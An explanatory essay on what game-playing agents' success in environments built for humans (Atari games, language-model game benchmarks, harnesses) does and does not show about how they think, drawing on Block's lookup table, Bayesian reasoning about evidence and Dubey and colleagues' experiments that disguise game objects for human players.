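# What agent success on environments built for humans does and does not show

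## Environments built for people, and what success in them is taken to show

An environment built for humans is a game, website, program or test whose designers chose its goals, cues and difficulty for human users. Artificial intelligence researchers have long put agents into such environments. An agent is a system that observes an environment, acts in it and receives a score for the result. The most widely used collection is the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, which runs several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, now play games too.

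*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists three good reasons to test agents on commercial games: the games vary enough to call for general competence, people find them interesting and hard, and an outside party made them, so experimenters could not have biased them towards a favoured method. But the designers also filled the games with things that suit people, so an agent's high score has more than one possible source. Researchers disagree widely about what such a score shows. *AI GameStore* (2026), a proposal to test models on rebuilt versions of popular games, holds that an agent that excels across the space of human games exhibits the core of human-like general intelligence. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) titled their study of Atari agents *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

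### How an agent comes to play a game

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, of 2015. It receives the last few frames of the screen as pixels. For each joystick action it outputs an estimate of the total reward to come, in which distant rewards count for less than near ones. The software carries out the action with the highest estimate, or now and then a random one, so that the agent runs into things it would otherwise miss. Any change in the game's score serves as the reward, and the training algorithm computes an error:

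$$\text{error} = R + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a') - q(s, a)$$

Here $q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. If the ball in *Breakout* knocks out a brick and the estimate had not accounted for it, the error is positive, and the algorithm adjusts the network to raise its estimate for that move. The network is given no definition of a ball. Training commonly lasts 200 million frames, which Machado and colleagues equate with about 38 days of continuous play.

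A language-model agent has been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first move, quite possibly including walkthroughs of the game, and its weights ordinarily stay fixed while it plays. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a test suite of six well-known games, uses the typical loop, in which software sends the model the game's current state, the model names an action (often after written reasoning), and the software executes it and sends the new state.

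That software is the harness, which the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* describes as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. A harness can account for much of an agent's performance. The one built in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a perception module, which can read the positions of objects directly from the game's internals and pass them on as text ("Box at (2,3)"), and a memory module, which stores recent moves and prompts the model to reflect on the last one. In *Candy Crush*, OpenAI's o3 scored 106 without these modules and 647 with them, in a single run of each; random play averages about 117. Across *lmgame-Bench*, 60 per cent of runs without a harness beat random play, compared with 86.7 per cent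 of runs with one.

The harness still affects how well stronger models score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already finished *Pokémon FireRed*, did surprisingly badly on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's own system. These scores therefore reflect the model and the harness together. A harness that supplies a table of coordinates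 also removes the need to see, which is part of what the game requires of a person.

### What designers put in for human players

How well a player does in a game depends partly on the player's priors. A prior is knowledge or an expectation that a player has before any experience of the environment, such as that things fall, that keys open locks, or that spikes hurt.

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined "affordance" for the actions that the world makes possible for a particular creature, whether or not the creature notices them. A ladder affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn. The design theorist Donald Norman brought the term to product design and came to regret how loosely designers used it. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, separates real affordances from perceived ones, meaning the actions a user believes possible, and argues that learned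 conventions matter more than affordances on a screen. For example, a player can point at any pixel, but pressing "up" in front of a drawn ladder makes a figure climb only by convention, which somebody who has never played a platform game may not know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, use "affordance" more broadly, as research on games usually does, for what an object in the game invites or permits. In that sense, much of an affordance depends on the player's priors. A network that starts with no priors has only the pixels to learn from, while a language model has at least been trained on text about ladders.

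Designers count on these priors. The regularities they put into an environment, called designer structure here, include recognisable objects. A key looks like a key, so a player can guess its purpose before touching it. Goals are usually visible too, such as a door at the top of the screen. Designer structure also includes the running score. Zhang and colleagues distinguish games that reward progress step by step, such as *Tetris*, from games like *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, which reward only the finished task. A climbing score encourages people, but a trial-and-error learner has almost nothing else to learn from. General learning agents failed for years at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where hundreds of actions may pass before the first points.

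Designers also arrange how people learn. A tutorial level introduces one hazard at a time, and later levels combine the hazards and speed them up. Failure sets the player back little, because most Atari games give several lives and a new game starts in seconds. An agent trained on these games gets the same instruction and can fail a few million times. Some researchers strengthened the signal to avoid dying by ending each training episode when the agent lost its first life. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, object that this gives the agent game-specific knowledge about avoiding death.

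Layouts repeat, too, which rewards practice, and on the Atari they repeat exactly. The console had no source of randomness, so in nearly every game the same key presses from the same start lead to the same result. Machado and colleagues exploited this with a program named the Brute, which records everything it has tried and follows the best sequence found so far, with infrequent random departures. In *Asterix* the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. The researchers then introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Memorising does not work in every game. In *Freeway* the Brute scored 1.1 points and DQN 32.2, even without sticky actions. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on a later Atari agent, notes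 that human-competitive scores should still be possible with sticky actions, since the games were designed for people to play.

### The human-normalised score and the Atari record

Atari games count points on wildly different scales, so researchers rescale each score against random play and a human reference:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

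The same human-normalised score can mean near-perfect play in one game and poor play in another. The scale puts random play at 0 and the human reference at 100 per cent. In *Skiing*, where scores are negative because time counts against the player, random play scores −17,098.1 and the human reference −4,336.9. An agent that scores −10,000 has gained 7,098.1 of the 12,761.2 points between them, or 55.6 per cent. A perfect run, −3,272, gets only 108.3 per cent, whereas the agent MuZero reached 27,469 per cent in *Beam Rider*.

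The claims that made Atari famous as a benchmark used this scale. In February 2015 Google DeepMind published DQN in *Nature* under a title beginning "Human-level control". Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) explain in *From Pixels to Actions* that one network design with one set of tuning parameters played 49 games, given only pixels, available actions and score. In more than half of them it reached over 75 per cent of a professional games tester's level. Five years later Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games of the standard set. It needed 5 billion frames to pass the reference on 51 games and 78 billion, about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed, to pass it on the last game, *Skiing*. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) then reduced the number of frames needed. Its agent, MEME,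 scored about 41,000 in *Alien* after 200 million frames, whereas Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion.

The usual human reference for Atari scores is far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues put the world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent. They called it misleading to describe agents as superhuman for beating the usual reference. Part of the gap comes from time, since record holders played for hours and most evaluations stopped the agent after 30 minutes. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) raised the same objection after Agent57. In presenting Agent57, Badia and colleagues had already conceded that the reference may underestimate what people can do, and treated it as a mark of "reasonable performance". That seems right, because a score of 100 per cent shows that the agent matched one particular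 human reference under one set of rules, but not how it did so.

### Three conclusions and a rival

People conclude from results like these that the agent has an ability, that it thinks as people do, or that it has the same motives as people. They easily move from one of these conclusions to another.

The claim closest to the data is that an agent can play the game it was tested on. DQN can play *Breakout* in the sense that it reliably scores well at the game as the emulator presents it. A claim about a broader ability, such as planning or spatial reasoning, also needs some reason to believe that the game measures that ability and little else (psychologists call this construct validity). Zhang and colleagues rely on construct validity when they argue that games with simple, intuitive rules mainly test perception, memory and reasoning.

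Claims about an agent's thinking concern the process behind its score, and quite different processes can produce the same moves. DQN learned by itself to dig a tunnel through one end of the *Breakout* wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, which looks a lot like insight. Kumaran and Hassabis compared one part of DQN's training, the replay of stored experience, with activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that reactivates recent experiences during rest. They hoped that such algorithms might help explain how humans learn, but a high score alone cannot establish that they do.

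An agent's motivation is even less like a person's. A person may play to rescue the princess, to beat a friend or to avoid chores. DQN's training used only the sign of each score change, so large and small rewards counted the same. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. In most games, scoring points also advances that goal, so the agent will look as though it shares it.

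A rival explanation to all three is that the agent has exploited designer structure. In *Pong*, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that relied on the opponent's paddle to return the ball, and they write of agents "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". A shortcut is a rule of this kind, which works in training because of an incidental regularity and fails once that regularity is gone.

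Exploitation and the other three can occur together. An agent that wins at *Pong* by reading the opponent's paddle still wins, so the narrow claim of ability holds. People also exploit the structure that designers put into games, and a person who heads for the key because it looks like a key is doing what the designer intended. The mixture also varies from game to game. In *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama, *lmgame-Bench* found that the models whose output most resembled fan transcripts of the game also scored best, a sign of recall. It then masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly, after which the correlation disappeared and the rankings followed the judged quality of the reasoning. For *Super Mario Bros.*, it tested whether models could put shuffled frames of the first level in order, and the few that showed some success were not systematically the better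 players. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a given success depends on each regularity.

### A key, a door and four players

This example uses an invented game, much like a real one on which Dubey and colleagues tested people. A small figure stands at the bottom left of the screen. Above it are three platforms joined by ladders, and the middle platform has spikes and a key. A door at the top opens only if the figure is carrying the key. Opening the door earns one point and ends the game. The layout never changes.

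A person without instructions looks at the screen for a few seconds, dies once on the spikes, fetches the key and opens the door. A deep reinforcement learning agent presses keys for several million steps, reaches the door by luck, and then gradually improves until it finishes every game. A language model receives a list from its harness ("Key at (7,4)", "Door at (2,9)", "Spikes at (5,6)"), writes that it should get the key first, and finishes on its second try. The last player is a script that replays the key presses recorded from one successful game, in the same order and with the same timing, without any input from the screen.

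All four players end with one point. If random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, each has a human-normalised score of 100 per cent. Yet hardly anyone would say that the script thinks or wants to open doors, and it works only in this layout and from this starting position. Showing that the other players differ from the script requires evidence other than the final score.

All four depend on something the designer supplied. The person depends on the drawing of the key and on knowing what keys do. The trained network depends on the point awarded at the door and perhaps on the platforms staying where they are, but its score doesn't show whether it has learned anything about keys. The language model may depend most on the words "key" and "door" in the harness's list, which reveal most of what the player has to do. The script needs every game to start in exactly the same way, and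 a single repeated key press could send it into the spikes.

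## What success can prove in principle about how an agent thinks

A script that replays recorded key presses can open the door in the key-and-door game as reliably as a person can. That is enough to refute an argument that people often make, seldom in full, when an agent does well in an environment built for humans:

1. People solve this task by a certain process, P.
2. The agent solves this task.
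3. Therefore the agent uses P.

Suppose P consists of recognising the key and the door, working out that the key opens the door, and planning a route that collects the key first. Both premises are then true of the script but the conclusion is false, which makes the argument deductively invalid. Adding the premise that only P can solve the task would make it valid, but the script is a counterexample to that premise.

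Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine a similar argument in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses artificial neural networks to model the brain. Researchers there often reason that if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then the model does what humans do. They find such a correlation and conclude that the model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes its first premise about something as complex as a brain. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, its output will correlate with human data. But nothing follows from that premise and a good correlation about how the model works. Concluding that it works like a person would be affirming the consequent, the same fallacy as seeing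 a wet street and concluding that it must have rained.

Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers apply their rule to successes but not to failures. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-recognition network will label it a gibbon. Under the rule, a network that clearly doesn't do what humans do should not correlate with human data at all. But researchers usually say that the network needs different training or a different design.

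Two mantelpiece clocks with the same face can both show the time even if one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, but nobody can learn how one works by opening the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability to mean that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Guest and Martin allow that a model might work exactly as human cognition does, but matching output can't establish that it does.

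### Block's lookup table

Each of those clocks contains a mechanism for keeping time, but the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine with hardly any mechanism. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

In the thought experiment, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with the machine for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a very large team could in principle write down every conversation in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the interrogator types the first sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers,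 the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

The key-and-door script fails as soon as the level changes, but Block's imagined machine has a sensible reply stored for every possible turn, so no question within the hour would expose it. Block still judged that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply, including any good puns. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

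He extended the argument from typing to sight. Suppose a creature's eyes work like a film camera and deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of such pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences that fit into an hour. The programmers could therefore list a response to each sequence. A video game's screen is already such a picture, with more colours. In principle, then, a table of responses could play any video game for any fixed length of time, and even make the mistakes a person would make.

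Block also gives a chess example that doesn't need an enormous table. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and passes each grandmaster's moves to the other. He is certain to score one point out of two, which would be a superb result for most players, and he needn't be able to play chess.

### Success as a matter of degree

Deduction is a severe standard, and nobody can deduce how another person thinks from what that person does, either. Success can still be evidence. It supports likeness to the extent that it is more probable if the agent works like a person than if it uses a shortcut. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

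$$\frac{P(\text{human-like} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{human-like})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{human-like})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

The left side gives the odds after the agent succeeds, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. The success changes the odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. This ratio uses probabilities of the result given the process, which is the direction Guest and Martin defend. They warn that adding "probably" to an argument doesn't help if the argument starts from the wrong conditional.

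Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is equally likely to use a human-like process or a shortcut. It would finish the key-and-door game with probability 0.9 if it used the human-like process and 0.8 if it used the shortcut. One success multiplies the odds of a human-like process by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so its probability rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. Even if an agent with a human-like process were certain to finish, the probability would rise only to about 56 per cent.

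Now someone moves the key to another platform. The human-like agent would finish this version with probability 0.85, but the shortcut would work with probability only 0.2. If the agent finishes again, the odds rise by a factor of 4.25 to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 per cent. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the altered level, because a shortcut would probably have failed there. (Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on agents that had already learned a game.)

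Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, for an agent of either kind, finishing the first level does not change its chance of finishing the second. This can easily be false. If the agent steers by the colour of the door, and the door is the same colour in both versions, the shortcut that worked once will probably work again, and 0.2 is far too low. In the extreme case, agents of both kinds always repeat what worked, so nine more successes on an unchanged level add no evidence. Multiplying ten ratios of 1.125 would then give 76 per cent, when the right answer is still 53 per cent.

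The calculation also leaves out a third explanation, that the agent plays well by a general method unlike a person's, such as searching through thousands of possible sequences of moves. If this explanation has the same success probabilities as the human-like process, and all three explanations start at a probability of one third, then after both successes the shortcut falls to about 9 per cent and the other two rise to about 45 per cent each. Moving the key does not distinguish those two. A researcher who wants to tell them apart needs a test on which they would lead to different results, such as different mistakes.

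### When a failure misleads

Failures are often harder to interpret than successes. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. An English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it.

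Babies drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that things fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that the floating surprises them. Firestone takes this to mean that they know things fall but may lack the motor control to hold on. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

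An agent's interface can hide its abilities, just as clumsy hands can hide an infant's. OpenAI's engineers nearly tripled a model's score on unfamiliar puzzle games by changing only what the harness let it keep. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a test of whether a model can track someone's mistaken belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show that ability in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

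A failure on the altered level is much weaker evidence against a human-like process if the harness often makes human-like agents fail too. In the invented example, a human-like agent fails that level with probability 0.15, and one using a shortcut fails with probability 0.8. Starting from even odds, a failure there alone would cut the probability of a human-like process to 16 per cent. If the harness often garbles the key's new position, so that even the human-like agent fails three times in four, the same failure lowers that probability only to 48 per cent.

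Firestone suggests several ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, most of them from research on vision. Researchers can put human limits on the machine. One team passed images through a model of the human retina before networks classified them. Alterations that still made the networks label a cat as a dog also misled people who saw the picture briefly. Researchers can also put a machine's limits on people. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.

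In other cases, people and networks need to be tested on different materials. People's ability to recognise an object drops abruptly once the visible patch gets too small. Networks' accuracy drops just as abruptly when the patches are selected for networks, but it seemed to decline gradually when experimenters used patches selected for people.

Game-playing agents can often see the whole map at all times, and calculate and react faster than any person. Firestone notes that these advantages could explain some of the strange play that experts have called "almost nonsensical", and that agents with the same limits as people might develop more human-like strategies.

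Firestone also described a difference between people and machines that seemed to persist under fair testing. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The networks passed information only from input to output, without feedback, and the experimenters suspected that this design was fundamentally limited. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning. Even in a well-controlled test, a network's failure may reflect that network and its training more than a limit of networks in general.

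### Abilities that do not look human

Researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but they seldom consider that a competent model might fail for other reasons. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls this neglect "auxiliary oversight". In one of its examples, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

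An excuse like this can be made for almost any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Whether an obstacle meets the second condition depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that an agent can plan, reading the screen is a separate ability, and the harness may fairly supply a list of coordinates. If the claim is that the agent plays *Pong* as people play it, seeing the ball is part of the ability.

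Even with such a rule, people can disagree about a particular test. Language models matched or surpassed average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" They did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet, and the experimenters concluded that the models had no general ability to draw analogies. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which these models did badly without a tool. Altering a task may therefore add new difficulties as well as disable the shortcut. The figure of 0.85 in the worked example depends on the unstated assumption that moving the key adds almost no difficulty of its own.

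The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the tendency to treat any strategy that differs from a person's as not real competence, however well it works. They compare a model that has memorised a huge list of sums with a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. The first model can't do sums missing from its list, but it would be odd to deny that the second can add just because it carries digits differently.

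An agent that wins a puzzle game by searching through far more moves than any person could consider may well be able to plan. But the more its success depends on that search, the less that success supports the conclusion that the agent thinks as people do. It may be chauvinistic to deny that an agent is competent because it works differently from people, but accepting its competence doesn't show that it is like them.

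A single network can also contain both a general method and a shortcut. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) found that a general method had formed while memorised answers still interfered with it. The networks did well on new sums only after further training had removed the memorised answers. Asking whether an agent's method is human-like or a shortcut is therefore too crude, since the answer may vary from one input to the next.

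People can also compare an agent with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Judges treat a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks competence and overlook the mistakes that people make on the same task. For example, the person playing the key-and-door game made a mistake and died on the spikes.

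### Alike in what respect?

An agent can resemble a person in some respects and not in others. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information: what it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both get 1,049 from 347 + 702. They compute the same thing, but the child works in tens, the calculator typically works in binary, and they have almost nothing in common physically.

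Scores and other outputs are evidence mainly of what an agent computes, and only for the inputs tested. Two players may choose the same action on every screen in a test but differ on the next screen. To learn about the agent's algorithm, researchers need results that would differ between algorithms that solve the same task. They can look at which problems take longer, what mistakes the agent makes and what happens when the task changes.

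Researchers can also look inside a network, but they need to be careful because, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, a feature they find in its activity may contribute little to what the network does. The evidence is stronger if changing the feature also changes the behaviour in the expected way. Evidence about the physical level comes from anatomy, recordings of neurons and the design of chips. Correlations between brain scans and a network's activity do not settle the matter because, as Guest and Martin note, brain data, like behaviour, are not in themselves a mechanism.

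"It thinks like a person" makes most sense as a claim about the algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf recommend comparing at that level because, if the definition of an ability included its physical parts, a silicon machine could never have any human ability, and no experiment would be relevant. But an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. Guest and Martin give the example of modern processors, which predict upcoming instructions and carry them out early, so the steps in the hardware differ from those in the programmer's code. Someone who says that an agent and a person use the same algorithm should therefore say how detailed the comparison is. Both might fetch the key before going to the door because the door needs it, but find their routes in entirely different ways.

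### Whether varied success leaves room for a trick

Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause, regardless of what the system is made of. A functionalist can agree with Block that the lookup table's inner workings are far too simple for intelligence, but reply that the example hardly matters in practice because an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks is unlikely to be relying on a trick.

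This reply is strong because the table would have to be enormous. Block himself estimated, very roughly, that an hour's conversation would have 100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful possibilities each, or 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), McDermott estimated that a table for about 50 exchanges would need some 10<sup>17,500</sup> entries. The volume of the observable universe is about 10<sup>185</sup> in the smallest units physicists use. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the table "works", but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

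Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer when the target is a definition of intelligence, because a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. It is much less useful for working out how an actual agent works, because that agent's program has to fit into a real computer.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that accepting this amendment means conceding his thesis, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He is right, but the condition adds little work for an experimenter, because the size of a program is easy to measure.

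McDermott goes further and disputes the claim that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. He argues that if a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn that program into a table, so we couldn't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. But even if it is intelligent, the table looks up each answer, whereas a person works it out. An agent's success therefore still doesn't show that it uses a human-like process.

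Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, because of the breadth of what language models can do. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California describes three increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than one decisive test. The first is adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. Frontier models had already met the first two levels when the article appeared in February.

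Success across many environments is better evidence of how an agent thinks only if the same trick wouldn't work in all of them. Atari games repeat exactly, so a lookup table needs only one good sequence of actions per game. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which Brute, a program that memorises such sequences, outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Those games seem very different to a human player, but the program could replay a memorised sequence in all of them.

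Sticky actions, which randomly repeat a key press, change what success can prove more than another dozen games would. They can split the game in two at every step, so there can be up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, different histories after 100 steps. Many of these histories lead to the same screen, which leaves far fewer cases for an agent that looks at the screen but doesn't help a program that follows a recording.

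Language models can use a trick that needs no table of every case. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model works out an answer from similar material in its training data without having seen the exact question. Success on a new level in a familiar style of game may therefore be weaker evidence than it looks, especially if thousands of people have written about games of that style. Block had also imagined a smaller machine with some stored conversations and a bag of tricks. McDermott objected that no short list of tricks would shrink the table nearly enough, and that making it small enough would require solving serious problems in AI research. Methods that solved those problems would be harder to describe as tricks.

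Success under varied conditions can make it very improbable that an agent relies on a crude shortcut, provided that the variation affects what the shortcut depends on. It is much weaker evidence that the agent thinks as humans do. Block imagined Martians who behave just like people but whose minds, as psychologists from both species discover, work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent.

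## Experiments that hide what the objects in a game mean

Moving the key to another platform changes the game itself. Researchers can also keep the rules and layout the same and change only how things look. If a player does much worse once the key no longer looks like a key, the player was probably relying on its appearance. An experiment that removes one element and measures what changes is called an ablation, and Dubey and colleagues ran a series of them with human players.

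The first experiment used a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people played it without instructions and finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with new textures that disguised the objects, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs.

For the main experiments, the researchers built a larger platform game that resembled *Montezuma's Revenge*. It worked like the key-and-door example, with an angry pink creature as an extra hazard, and restarted after every death. The researchers then redrew the game several times, keeping the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. They had up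 to 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing.

| Version | What changed | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings masked | Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | Hazards looked like coins and ice cream, the key and door like hazards, ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
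| Objects hidden among decoys | Coloured blocks, mostly fakes, covered the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances masked | Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Visual similarity removed | As above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladder control changed | Climbing took "up", then left and right in turn | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
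| All object cues removed | All the visual masks at once | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

Players also took about three minutes when the researchers reversed the arrow keys or turned the screen on its side so that things fell sideways.

The effect of the pictures is clearest for the key and the door. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key first. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players did, and players spent a larger share of their playing time getting from the key to the door. Players who could see a key and a door had evidently worked out the order of the task in advance. Reversing the objects' meanings slowed players more than masking those meanings did, presumably because players kept acting on what the objects appeared to be.

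Blocks helped players even when their appearance had no meaning, because players could see that the platforms held only a few distinct things and could visit them one by one. Once decoys were added, players no longer knew where to look. Similarity also helped, because a player who discovered that one striped patch was climbable could try the other striped patches. The researchers recorded how long players took to reach each height on the screen. Players were slow at first and then sped up when only affordances were masked, but they were still slow near the top when similarity was removed as well.

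Dubey and colleagues concluded that specific knowledge about keys, ladders and spikes matters, but that two general expectations matter more: that distinct things are worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. They also noted that infants acquire such knowledge in roughly this order of importance. Babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months.

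This ranking is less certain than the separate results because the decoy version also masked meanings and the similarity version also masked affordances. Masking meanings multiplied the original time by 2.4, and adding decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8. Masking affordances multiplied the original time by 2.6, and removing similarity multiplied it by a further 1.6. The general expectations matter at least as much as the specific knowledge when measured in added minutes, but less when measured in ratios.

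When all the object cues were removed, so many players dropped out that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. The remaining players' routes became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time of 20 minutes likely understates the difficulty, because the people who gave up were probably doing worst and nobody could play for more than half an hour. The researchers also built a version that added reversed gravity and scrambled controls, which they found extremely hard themselves, even after playing hundreds of games on an earlier version.

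All of these results come from platform games, where ladders and look-alike platforms matter in a way they wouldn't in a card game. The players also brought habits from other platform games, such as expecting to make progress by moving up and to the right.

### A learning agent as a control

A redrawn game may be harder for people only because the screen is more cluttered. To test this, Dubey and colleagues gave redrawn games to a deep reinforcement learning agent with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. If the redrawn games slowed the agent as much as they had slowed people, clutter would be a good explanation.

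No available agent could solve the large game, so the researchers redrew the small one with the robot and the princess. Even in the small game, a standard learning method did not come close to finishing after 10 million steps, because the only reward came at the end. They therefore used a curiosity-based agent, which also computes its own reward when the result of an action is hard to predict. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances did not significantly affect this agent. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed.

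The researchers attribute the exception to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of the image. What such a network learns about a texture in one corner of the screen carries over to the same texture elsewhere. The design thus builds in the assumption, before any training, that things that look alike behave alike. Most agents that learn from pixels therefore do not start entirely from nothing.

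The control makes it less likely that clutter alone slowed people down, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence about people. The agent played a different and smaller game. The reported averages cover five successful runs per version, so they would not show whether a redrawn version made more runs fail. Five runs could also easily miss a moderate difference. And a screen that confuses people might not confuse a network, so the agent's results don't quite rule out that people simply found the picture hard to read.

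These cues can explain only part of the gap between people and agents. The agent needed about 4 million inputs on the small game, with or without the disguise. That was about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the original and about 600 times as many as they needed on the disguised version. People playing the disguised version could not tell what the objects were, but they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that a game has a goal.

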